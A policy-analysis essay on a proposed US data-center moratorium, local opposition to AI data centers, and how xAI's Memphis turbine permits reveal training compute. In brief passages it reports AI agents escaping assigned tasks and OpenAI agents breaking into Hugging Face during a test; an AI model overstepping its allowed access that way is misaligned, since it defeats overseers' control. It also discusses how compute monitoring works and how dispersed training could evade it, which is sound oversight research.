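| They create union jobs with strong labor standards | Labor |

Only the first condition concerns what AI systems can do, and its reference to civil rights is the main part of the bill that reflects the fairness agenda. The emphasis is almost the opposite in the findings, where data centers barely appear.

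The first condition matters more than a count of conditions suggests. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model, which neither California nor New York does, so it would be much stronger than any rule either state has passed. But it is a poor fit for catastrophic risk because it covers all "artificial intelligence products", which could include a photo editor as well as a frontier model, and applies only at release. A company could build a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so during a company test.

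The list of conditions does make the alliance harder to split. Clean power and a promise on household bills wouldn't be enough to end the halt, which would continue until Congress had also passed laws on the approval of AI products and the treatment of workers. Companies that wanted to build data centers would have a reason to press for laws they might otherwise oppose.

The same arrangement could let disagreement over one agenda hold back the others. If Congress agreed on safety reviews but deadlocked over how to share the companies' wealth, the safety law could take effect but the halt would remain, so developers would get nothing in return for accepting the reviews. Environmental groups would face the same problem if Congress protected household bills but failed to agree on safety.

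Some of the conditions may be impossible to meet if officials read them strictly. Almost any data center that draws power from gas plants contributes to climate change, and no policy can guarantee that AI won't displace anyone. But the bill doesn't require a court or agency to decide whether Congress has met the conditions. The halt ends when a law expressly ends it, and a later Congress could pass such a law without meeting any of the conditions if their supporters lacked the votes to stop it.

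### Quarterly reports and the power to inspect

The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a report every quarter on each AI data center in the country, and publish it online. Each report would have to cover:

- water use, energy use and infrastructure needs
- greenhouse gas emissions, with air quality measurements from the site's boundary
- wastewater, waste heat, cooling chemicals and noise
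- wages, benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs
- financing, and agreements on land, utilities or with government bodies
- a certification that the site has received no public subsidies

The last item would be awkward to apply to an existing site that has already received a tax break, and the bill doesn't explain how to handle that case. The reporting duty has no end date, so it would continue after construction resumed.

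A resident or a grid planner could learn a great deal from the Secretary's reports, but an official looking for dangerous training runs would learn much less. The Secretary wouldn't have to report which chips a site contains, how much computation they perform, how much of it goes to training, or which developer is using them. Financing details and utility contracts might show which technology company is behind a site, but not what it is training there.

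The Secretary could also issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance with the halt and the reporting rules. A site below 20 megawatts falls under the halt only if a company uses it for AI at scale, so an inspector would have good grounds to ask what the site runs. The items listed for the report are a minimum, so it could include others.

A determined Secretary could probably use these powers to ask about chips and large training runs, but the bill does not require this of a Secretary who cares only about water and electricity. The simplest improvement for catastrophic risk policy would be to add chips, training compute and the developer's identity to the required contents, since the bill already provides a way to check them.

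### The export ban

From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage to any country without laws comparable to those in the table. The ban would apply only to hardware for AI data centers or for training or running AI models at scale. It would also cover resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

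The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), says the ban would "promote global AI safety coordination". It describes the laws other countries would need as protecting humanity from existential risks, as well as protecting workers and the environment. The bill never uses the words "existential risks". Foreign governments would have to match the eight conditions, including those on subsidies and union jobs.

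Probably no country meets the conditions, and the US wouldn't either on the day the ban began. The ban would therefore affect allies as well as China. A government that tested frontier models rigorously, which is the kind of safety policy the sponsors say they want to spread, could still lose access to American chips if it subsidized its data centers.

### Relocation abroad

Purser's main practical objection is that companies would build elsewhere. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of energy and land use, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to neighboring Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She also points to the Middle East, where forecasters expect capacity to grow from 1,000 to 3,300 megawatts in five years. The US would lose influence over sites that moved, and some would go to places with weaker environmental rules.

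A reader replied on Asterisk that the export ban changes this, and called the bill "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". This is a strong reply because Singapore could stop construction at home but could not control the supply of chips to its neighbors' data centers. Its experience is therefore weak evidence about a halt combined with an export ban. If both the halt and the ban worked, American chip companies would have few legal buyers for new AI hardware at home or abroad.

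Purser conceded that the bill would slow AI at least marginally if it were politically plausible, but she still objected to how it would use American leverage. She argued that the US lead in chips is shrinking and that long-lasting controls push other countries to develop their own chips, so the US should use its lead to promote safety rather than to export American labor and environmental priorities. Her critic answered that China is already trying as hard as it can to catch up and is still years away. Even if that is right, it is an argument for export controls, which Congress could adopt without any of the other conditions.

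Opponents in Congress also worry about China. The Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed with the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag". Supporters can answer that the bill would also cut China off from American chips, though it couldn't stop Chinese companies from building with their own.

The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* replies instead that many countries are waiting for someone to take a credible first step toward governing AI together, and cites the Paris summit as evidence. The summit is weak evidence, since the governments there mostly competed for investment in new data centers.

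### Too many demands, and a party label

Purser calls the conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and thinks tying so many problems to one solution makes Congress less likely to fix any of them. She would rather see an AI safety institute with the power to require evaluations of frontier models, whistleblower protections, and export controls that don't depend on the rest.

Purser also argued that Sanders's real concern was local construction, because one of his statements in February listed the environment and electricity costs first, then jobs, then AI safety. A reader objected that the March announcement opened with the safety of humanity. Purser answered that the bill's operative provisions still emphasized labor and resources just as much. The number of conditions in the table supports her, although approval before release might affect developers more than any other condition.

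Another reader defended the mixture as a way to build a coalition, arguing that people drawn to the bill by pollution or jobs may start to take dangerous AI seriously because its sponsors take their concerns seriously too. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Food & Water Watch and Sewell promoted the bill by citing concerns they already had, which shows that it can attract such people but not that it changes their minds.

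The objection about party branding comes from supporters of a moratorium as well as critics. The writer in The New Republic, who lives in rural North Carolina, argues that local campaigns succeed because conservatives and progressives both want a say over their land and water. A Michigan Republican led a bipartisan moratorium effort, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting communities limit construction. A national bill that emphasizes redistribution and climate justice could make conservatives feel that the cause isn't theirs.

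Purser also fears that AI safety could become a "left" issue just when it needs support from both parties, though she allows that the bill might instead prompt Republicans to think harder about governing AI. No Republican had joined as a sponsor by the end of August, which is more consistent with her fear. A writer in City Journal, a conservative magazine, accused Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez of using understandable fears about bills, jobs and children to advance a "dangerous agenda". On the left, a critic on ZNetwork thought the bill accepted too much of the existing AI economy.

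### Two later proposals

On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a forthcoming bill focused on catastrophic risk alone. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

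Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary has no conditions on electricity, climate, subsidies or union labor. The announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gave the summer's escapes by AI agents as a reason for acting.

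The new proposal addresses the models directly, roughly as Purser had asked, but goes much further than her list. Sanders returned to catastrophic risk within six months with a stricter plan, which counts against the idea that the moratorium bill had used up the time he had for the subject. The plan may have been easier to write because he no longer had to fit the other demands around it.

Steady-state economists, who want the economy to stop growing in physical size, have instead tied the environmental and catastrophic risk agendas more closely together. In November their organization, CASSE, proposed a Limits to AI Act. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), by Kirsten Stade, presents the act as a limit on AI's threats to "humanity and the natural world". Stade begins with AI agents that escaped their assigned tasks and the possibility of human extinction, then turns to harms that people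 already suffer from energy and water use and from air and noise pollution. Stade notes that the largest data center of 2010 could draw 100 megawatts and that Nvidia has announced plans for one a hundred times larger.

Sanders's moratorium bill combines demands from different groups, which can each support it for their own reasons. Stade offers the shared reason that leaders eager for record growth give little weight to human welfare. This is more coherent, and people who fear extinction and people who fear for their water supply would not need to bargain with each other. But it depends on both groups distrusting economic growth, and many of the farmers, union members and AI researchers who might support a moratorium don't distrust it.

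## Whether opposition to data centers helps catastrophic risk policy

Towns and counties have blocked individual data center projects, and New York has paused permits for large sites, but Congress hasn't halted construction. Most people in these fights talk about water, power bills and noise. Writers who worry about where AI is heading disagree about whether the fights will make AI safer.

### Projects, groups and votes

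Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed from January to March 2026, roughly as many projects as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch tracks political risks to data centers and sells detailed versions of its reports. The number of active opposition groups it counts rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, across 49 states, according to Fortune (2026).

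Later counts are smaller, though not all are comparable. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports Relae's count of 16, which includes only projects that opposition stopped altogether. Local governments formally denied seven of those and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* separately counts nearly 100 projects that faced some opposition in 2025.

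| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Heatmap | Canceled | at least 25 | not given |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2025 | Relae | Stopped | 7 | not given |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

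The fall from 75 to 45 doesn't necessarily mean opposition weakened. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments adopting restrictions before anyone has proposed a site, and the count leaves out projects that were never proposed. The dollar figures are also hard to interpret, because they are developers' plans for several years of spending and a delayed project may still go ahead.

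In the November elections, voters in dozens of American cities approved restrictions or bans on data centers (AFP, *'We're not for sale'*, 2026). Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums and had 21 data center measures on its ballots (Rogelberg, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, 2026). Voters there overwhelmingly chose to restrict very large data centers (Costello and Nissley, *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). A group in the state now wants a constitutional amendment, but November's record turnout has made this harder (Kasler, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, 2026).

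### What opponents object to

Gizmodo reports that the share of Americans who would oppose a data center near their home rose from 42% to 51% to 71% in three polls over nine months by Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet. A Gallup survey in May 2026 found 70% opposed, according to TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*. People told Gallup they would rather live next to a nuclear power plant.

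The reasons people give depend on how the pollster asks. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, they mentioned water and energy most often. Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental impact and thinks most of the alarm about it is mistaken, has gone through the rest of the answers. Gallup recorded negative views of AI from 14% of opponents and specific concerns about AI from 13%. These groups may overlap, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. In July, Fox News asked voters for their primary reason, and they too mostly named the effects of the data centers themselves.

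The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* instead asked people how much each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced them. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five. People readily agree with a reason that a pollster suggests, so this method probably overstates the importance of AI. Gallup's method probably understates it, since many people stop after giving one or two reasons. AI seems to be a secondary motive for many opponents and the main one for a minority.

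Most opponents of data centers don't live near one. Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026) reports that 8% of opponents said they lived near one, in a poll of 6,800 Americans by the consulting firm Milltown Partners. Fortune (2026) gives 8% as the share of all Americans who know they live near one. Pew found that living near an existing or planned site has little effect on people's views, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

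People who live near data centers don't object to them much more than everyone else, as would be expected if the only complaints were noise and dry wells. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) therefore treats data centers as a proxy for anxiety about AI and the companies behind it. Masley thinks years of news stories about water and electricity explain the pattern better. He points out that most Americans like Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and that they don't mind Amazon's warehouses, which would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to hurt the company. But AI data centers poll noticeably worse than traditional ones, which could be because of AI or because AI sites are much bigger.

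An experiment could help decide between these explanations. If people object because of water use, telling them that a site will use very little should make many of them more supportive. Masley cited a survey in which this seemed to raise support by 31 points, but retracted the claim after a reader showed that 31% was the share of people who became more supportive, by an unknown amount.

Even opponents who mention AI may be thinking of jobs or junk content. Masley finds almost none of the concerns behind catastrophic risk policy in the written answers, so opposition to data centers doesn't show that the public wants such policy.

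### Whether the backlash makes people take AI less seriously

Masley is an unusual critic of the movement against data centers because he also fears an AI catastrophe. In a later essay, he judges the backlash to be neutral to somewhat negative for safety, but says he is deeply unsure.

He worries that environmental anger feeds a belief that AI is useless. It is hard to believe both that a chatbot wastes a scandalous amount of energy on an answer and that it is powerful. Some people he met had never tried a chatbot because they had heard it was so bad for the environment. They had therefore not seen how fast the models improve, which he considers the easiest argument for taking the risks seriously.

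Polls of the general public give some reason to doubt this. According to Axios' *The new existential threat to AI*, Pew found that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and that adults under 30 worry mainly about jobs. Someone who expects AI to take their job doesn't think it is useless. Masley's description may better fit some of the movement's intellectual supporters, since several of them call the AI boom a bubble. A survey could test this by asking data center opponents how much energy a prompt uses and what current models can do, then checking whether people who overestimate the energy use also underestimate the models' abilities.

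Masley also objects to false statistics. Politicians have repeated the claim that data centers raised electricity bills by 267%, but that figure was for the wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a closed nuclear plant in New York. A well-known headline about taps running dry next to a Meta data center was about its construction, not its normal water use. Masley thinks people who warn of an AI catastrophe are already asking the public to believe something extreme, and that the public will stop listening if they also pass on rumors. His objection is partly a prediction about credibility and partly a view about honesty, which no poll could refute. It doesn't apply to anyone who joins a local campaign and gets the numbers right.

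### How much a local ban slows AI

Masley's most important factual claim is that blocked data centers get built somewhere else. By his figures, all the data center buildings of 2028 would cover about as much ground as Disney World, so land is plentiful. Power is scarcer, but counties compete for the projects that others turn away. He also says that frontier training happens on perhaps a dozen campuses, and that he knows of no local fight that has blocked one. If he is right, a ban would mostly raise the price of using AI, and the training runs he fears would continue.

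AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports the movement but acknowledges that some developers respond to local bans by choosing neighboring districts with weaker protections. It gives the example of a project that moved across the state line from Memphis. In Michigan, Saline township, which has 3,000 people, voted to reject a site backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and won a settlement that let them build. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, voters restricted data centers by about two to one in April, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). But the measure covers future projects, not the $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle that the city already had, which Ballotpedia says would need an estimated 3,500 megawatts.

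Ohio may provide a better test. Law360's *Ohio Voters Limit Data Centers In Ballot Question Test* reports that voters there opposed projects including some for Amazon and Meta. A photograph in *Voters' data center backlash puts cities in the spotlight, experts say* (Lawrence, 2026) shows a "Vote Yes to Ban Data Centers" sign outside a house near Prometheus, Meta's AI supercluster in New Albany. If votes like these stop a site that a company needs for frontier training, Masley's claim will no longer hold.

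Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who withdrew his own version of the distraction argument, estimates that banning data centers in one state for a year would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, assuming that nobody builds the blocked sites elsewhere. Masley cites this estimate to show how little a state ban matters. He considers the assumption unrealistic, so he would expect an even shorter delay.

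The estimate also depends on the state's share of new AI capacity and on how much AI progress comes from more hardware. For a rough calculation, suppose the state would have hosted 2% of the country's new AI capacity, an equal share for each of 50 states, and that progress slows in proportion. The delay is then 2% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 175 hours, roughly a week. If half of AI progress comes from better methods rather than more hardware, the delay falls to about 88 hours.

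A delay of only 5 to 10 hours requires one of two further assumptions. Either companies protect training by cutting back the services they sell, so that only 6% to 11% of the remaining loss reaches the development of new models, or the state has 0.1% to 0.2% of new capacity instead of 2%. Either is plausible for a typical state. But the estimate is an average, and only a few sites matter most for catastrophic risk. A state with 10% of new capacity would cause five times the delay of one with 2%, or one to two days if companies protected training to the same degree. A state about to host the next big training campus could delay that campus's owner far longer.

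Masley makes one exception. He says a national moratorium on construction, combined with strict export controls on chips, might count as good governance of AI, and that this is the main way he could be wrong about the backlash. The same arithmetic supports this exception. Fifty times 5 to 10 hours is only 10 to 21 days, but if all construction stopped for a year, companies would find it much harder to protect training because they would have no new capacity to divide up. With no protection at all, the delay in this calculation would be half a year. Developers also couldn't move to another state, and the export controls would make it harder for them or for China to build abroad.

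Supporters can reply that local victories help put a national halt on the agenda. AI Now uses the relocation problem to argue for a federal moratorium, and McLaren's report appeared a week after some leading House Democrats called for one. The bill Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced includes an export ban. However, a national halt is unlikely while President Trump is in office, because he has defended the industry (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*).

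### Indirect leverage

David Karpf, who writes about the politics of technology, thinks local fights against data centers can work even if every project moves elsewhere. Energy use isn't among his ten biggest concerns about AI. He was responding to a column in which David Wallace-Wells called data centers a distraction and asked how zoning fights would stop a few tech oligarchs from making everyone else obsolete.

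Karpf calls data center activism a "bankshot", a billiards shot that bounces off the cushion before it hits its target. In Karpf's account, AI companies depend on investors who believe that a radically different future is arriving fast, and the companies sustain that belief by regularly releasing new products and predictions. Local opposition slows construction, which slows these releases. Investors then lose faith, the bubble bursts, and the executives who now make the decisions lose much of their political power. The public can then have a real say in how companies build and use AI.

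He argues that people use local government because it listens to them, while the White House won't and members of Congress fear the industry's campaign money. He compares them to victims of deepfake pornography, who often get a faster response from a website by claiming a copyright violation than by reporting harassment.

The industry fears much the same sequence. Axios describes AI executives and Republicans as in "full panic mode" that angry voters will slow construction, leaving companies short of computing power and leading investors to question the spending. Meta has announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it owns or plans data centers. This counts against Masley's impression that the companies are not very worried, though $1 billion is small compared with the $600 billion that Goldman Sachs expects US AI investment to reach this year.

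Delay does seem to hurt investors. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center finances and found that how soon a site gets power affects returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do. But this also implies that companies will go wherever they can connect fastest, as Masley says, so the model supports Karpf only if enough places resist at once.

Someone who fears a catastrophe could welcome a crash without agreeing that AI is overvalued, because a crash would leave less money for training frontier models. It is less clear what would follow, and Karpf himself worries that the companies may become too big to fail and demand a bailout. He doesn't claim that a freer public would ask for safety tests or incident reports, and the polls on motives suggest that people might ask for cheaper electricity instead.

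### Democratic control and corporate power

Astra Taylor, an organizer and filmmaker, and Saul Levin, an environmental organizer, made a related argument in The Guardian in May 2026. They were replying to Holly Buck, a scholar of environmental policy, who had called a moratorium a strategic blunder for the left. Buck wants governments to regulate AI as a public utility and warned that a moratorium would push the burdens onto places with weaker rules.

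In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor says she likes the idea of democratic governance but that nobody can govern an industry without leverage over it. She argues that nobody asked the public whether it wanted AI in schools and workplaces, and that ordinary citizens have no direct line to the president. She calls a data center a "chokepoint" where they can meet, find allies and refuse something the companies need. She hopes this will prepare the way for national rules on AI and a jobs guarantee.

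Buck's point about burdens moving elsewhere gets no direct answer there. Taylor comes closer in The New Republic's *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy*, where she takes up the complaint that local fights are a game of whack-a-mole. She answers that each fight creates organizers even when the developer leaves, and she belongs to a group chat with people from 45 states who see themselves as part of a larger effort. This claim about political capacity could be tested by seeing whether these people go on to campaign for other laws on AI. Her separate belief that towns should have a say over what companies build in them doesn't depend on whether local control reduces catastrophic risk.

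Taylor doesn't share the usual reasons for fearing extinction, and she thinks much of the talk about superintelligence is science fiction. But she believes executives when they put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 20% to 25%, and she finds it "demented" that they carry on at such odds. Many safety researchers would agree with her conclusion that these people shouldn't be deciding alone.

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), another Guardian article, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders support the opposition but want it to pursue broader goals. They find that campaigns do best against speculative projects that might never have gone ahead, and that well-financed projects usually survive. Companies may even be counting on critics to argue about buildings while they pursue the far larger prize of replacing whole professions. Schneier and Sanders want taxes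 on AI computation, state regulation, limits on money in politics, and AI systems under public control.

Their proposal would give the movement a broader purpose, but that purpose does not suit catastrophic risk policy very well. They call the concentration of wealth and power the greatest existential risk from AI, and dismiss the election fight over AI safety as more marketing than principle. In their view, organizers should reject the idea that Anthropic's and OpenAI's products are dangerously powerful, because both companies profit from it. State regulation could still include safety testing, but a campaign that followed their advice would have little reason to ask for it.

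### Who gets credit for being tough on AI

Masley imagines two candidates, one who wants strict rules for advanced models and one who wants to ban data centers. He suspects that voters would see the second as tougher on AI companies. A politician who had backed a moratorium could then claim to have done something about AI, and a second bill, on frontier models, would seem unnecessary. This resembles the distraction argument, except that the limited resource is political credit.

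AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation* says the two kinds of rules go "hand in hand", but this is more a hope than an answer to the objection. New York offers better evidence for that view, since several legislators sponsored both its frontier safety law and its moratorium bill. When one of them, Alex Bores, ran for Congress, super PACs funded by Silicon Valley spent money against him.

Politicians who took up the subject in 2026 fit Masley's description more closely. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had boasted of a $20 billion Amazon investment, but during his reelection campaign he attacked "predatory developers" and signed an order with new requirements on energy costs, jobs, transparency and the environment. None of the requirements Axios lists concerns AI models' capabilities. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor ran advertisements attacking his opponent for welcoming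 AI data centers. Teirstein and Yoder (2026) report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Trump ally, asked lawmakers to rein in data center construction.

This doesn't show that data center politics displaced anything, since Shapiro might never have proposed a law on frontier models. New York passed its frontier law before data centers became a major election issue, so its case can't show whether the order in which a state takes up the two issues matters. The states to watch are those with data center restrictions but no frontier law. If their legislators reject such a law in 2027 on the grounds that they have already dealt with AI, Masley will have been right. Brookings raises a related concern, that moratoriums may quiet public anger for a while without slowing projects already underway.

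### Whether dispersal would hide large training runs

Masley considers it lucky that frontier models need a few gigantic campuses that give off a lot of heat, because outsiders can find them. Pressure to spread the computers among smaller buildings, or put them in space, would make training harder to monitor. Sites that moved abroad would also be beyond the reach of American law.

This worry is still hypothetical. A project that moves to the next county or state, like the one near Memphis, doesn't become smaller. Developers also have reason to keep a training run together, because chips in distant buildings take longer to exchange data. Permit rules that exempted small sites, and let a company split a campus to qualify, could weaken that incentive. Schneier and Sanders expect computing to spread to phones and personal machines, but because of smaller models, not protests.

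But the movement also pushes for disclosure. Taylor says secrecy is one of the things that angers people most, because developers make officials sign nondisclosure agreements and much of a city council often doesn't know what is planned. Relae lists transparency among the main themes of the cancellations it tracked. Whatever its reasons, a town that forces a developer to reveal its name and power demand makes a large site easier to find.

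### What safety organizations have done

Masley says that, to his knowledge, no AI safety group promotes misleading claims about data centers. Most of those he knows will explain what is wrong with the water figures if asked, and nobody senior in the field has asked him to keep quiet to slow AI down. This is one insider's account, and it does not show how many groups support local campaigns on accurate grounds.

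Campaigners for AI regulation have no common approach to data centers. The Seismic Foundation left them out of the 18 messages it tested, while the script that Engagious recommends opens with them. Schneier and Sanders describe congressional races in which a PAC linked to Anthropic spent money to support AI safety, which they take to mean heavier rules for developers. According to Brookings, the Guardrails Alliance, a group of employees at AI companies, collects small donations to promote limits on how companies develop and use AI. Both groups focused on elections and national policy, while the fights over data centers took place in zoning boards and county meetings.

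Masley doesn't want safety advocates to avoid those meetings. He thinks the backlash is a good opportunity to get many more people thinking about AI, and he suggests treating opponents as intelligent friends who are wrong about one question but may still want to hear about the larger one.

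## What electricity data reveal about AI training: xAI in Memphis

Frontier developers rarely publish how many chips they use or where they train their models. Outsiders have unusually good evidence about xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, mostly because people near its data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, objected to the exhaust from its gas turbines. Their complaints led to permits, aerial photographs and a federal lawsuit, which together show how much electricity the company can generate for its computers. The people who gathered this evidence wanted cleaner air, but someone overseeing frontier models could also use it, to the extent that generating capacity indicates computing capacity.

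### The turbines at Colossus 1

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. Local officials had negotiated with the company in private for months, and they told the public little about where the electricity would come from. Residents were the first to notice rows of gas turbines at the site, later called Colossus 1. In August the county health department, which issues air permits, searched its records and found no permits for the turbines. This account comes from *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which has represented the objectors throughout.

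xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 turbines. In April the law center had the site photographed from the air and counted 35. The mayor said that only 15 of them were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 in operation. In June the NAACP, the civil rights organization, threatened to sue, and xAI removed the turbines that its application didn't cover. The county granted the permit on July 2. According to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, none of the machines had had a permit or smog controls until then.

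An official who relied on the application would have missed 20 of the 35 turbines. The paperwork can also obscure who is behind a site. The Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) doesn't mention xAI. It lists the permit holder as CTC Property LLC, which asked in April 2026 to reduce the 15 turbines to 12.

### A power plant across the state line

In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. On July 25, xAI's vice president of operations emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the company's plans. The department replied four days later with its *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), which treated the turbines as "mobile," and therefore exempt from permits, because each would stay on a trailer.

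The exemption meant that xAI did not need a public application or hearing, but its consultant kept the regulator informed by email. The NAACP attached those emails to the lawsuit it filed in April 2026. They show that three turbines were on site in August 2025 and that the plans grew almost every time the consultant wrote. State officials had known about the turbines for three months when neighbors began complaining about the noise in November. The law center calls these complaints the first public sign that unpermitted turbines were running there.

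The table combines the emails and photographs in the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) with the permits and the law center's timeline.

| Date | Site | Evidence | Gas turbines | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Colossus 1 | Aerial photographs | 35 | not given |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | County permit | 15 allowed | not given |
| September 10, 2025 | Southaven | Consultant's email | 18 planned | 400.5 MW |
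| October 31, 2025 | Southaven | Aerial and thermal photographs | 18, at least 9 running | not given |
| January 3, 2026 | Southaven | Aerial photographs | at least 27 | at least 495 MW |
| March 10, 2026 | Southaven | State permit | 41 allowed | about 1,200 MW |
| April 7, 2026 | Colossus 1 | County notice | 12 requested | not given |

The turbines' total capacity is somewhat uncertain even if the count is accurate. The NAACP's ratings for each model add up to 495 megawatts for all 27 turbines. For the first 18, the same ratings add up to only about 354 to 360 megawatts, compared with the consultant's total of 400.5. The consultant's total can be matched exactly by rating the smallest model at 16.5 megawatts, the most common large model at 25, and a single turbine called the M35 at 35. At those ratings, all 27 turbines would generate 566 megawatts, 14% more than the NAACP's figure.

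Installed capacity also differs from use. The nine turbines visibly running on October 31 total 153 to 165 megawatts by the NAACP's ratings, less than half of what was installed. The others may have been idle because Colossus 2 wasn't finished, or because xAI wanted spares. A single thermal photograph can't distinguish between these explanations.

Mississippi Free Press reports in *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* that the 41 permanent turbines are meant to replace the 27. According to Desoto County News' *Public hearing set for proposed gas-fired power plant*, xAI's application lists each turbine model and a continuous capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. State rules limited testimony at the hearing to pollution and natural resources. Residents could raise water use but not noise or jobs, and the permit board had no reason to ask what xAI would train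 with the electricity.

The law center says xAI added six more turbines in March, and on May 6 the NAACP asked the court to stop the unpermitted turbines while the case continued, according to Mitchell Williams' *Citizen Suit Enforcement/Clean Air Act* (2026). In its original complaint, the NAACP estimated potential emissions at about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By the fall, the alleged figure was over 5,000 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

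On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she accepted that the regulator had told xAI its turbines were exempt, but ruled that the court wasn't bound by that view and that the plant isn't a mobile source under federal rules. On October 19, the same court had rejected a Justice Department attempt to end the case. The October 30 ruling also affirmed that the NAACP had standing to sue, according to *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026).

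The dispute over trailers matters for public information as well as air quality. If the exemption had held, a developer could have built half a gigawatt of generating capacity for AI without filing a public application, and outsiders would have had to detect it from physical signs such as noise.

The suit connects the environmental case to part of the fairness agenda. The NAACP regards pollution as a civil rights issue and notes that about 39% of Southaven's residents and more than half of those in neighboring Horn Lake are Black. It wants the court to make xAI obtain permits, install pollution controls and pay penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Even if the court granted all of this, xAI would not have to disclose anything about its models.

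### From fans and generators to chips

Before the turbines arrived in Memphis, researchers had proposed overseeing AI through its computing hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argued that compute is a better point of control than data or algorithms. Frontier training needs large data centers of specialized chips, and outsiders can detect these sites. Officials can count chips and their operations, suppliers can deny chips to a buyer, and only a few companies make the chips. The Memphis evidence supports the claim about detection, although gathering it required lawyers and aircraft as well as permits.

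Counting chips is harder, because gas turbine permits don't list them. In November 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched a free database of large AI data centers (Epoch AI 2025, newsletter). At the time, it expected several sites to need a gigawatt of power soon. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group makes its estimates. The method is roughly as follows.

1. **Find the site.** Analysts start from news, company statements or satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.
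2. **Check that it is an AI data center.** Three things together distinguish one from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators, and a substation.
3. **Estimate the power.** Almost all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much they can draw. Analysts count the units and their fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from product specifications. They multiply the two figures and divide by an allowance for other sources of heat. The result is the "IT power", which goes to the computing equipment alone. Multiplying it by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, gives the power of the whole site.
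4. **Infer the chips.** If nobody has disclosed the type, analysts work from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. They divide the IT power by the chip's rated power and usually by a further 1.74, to allow for the rest of the server and the network.
5. **Calculate the compute.** Multiplying the number of chips by the FLOP/s of each gives the site's theoretical maximum.

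Analysts use permits mainly to check these steps. Most data centers need an air permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application may include the number and size of the generators, blueprints and the owner's name. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the water flow through the towers, which converts to almost exactly the same figure.

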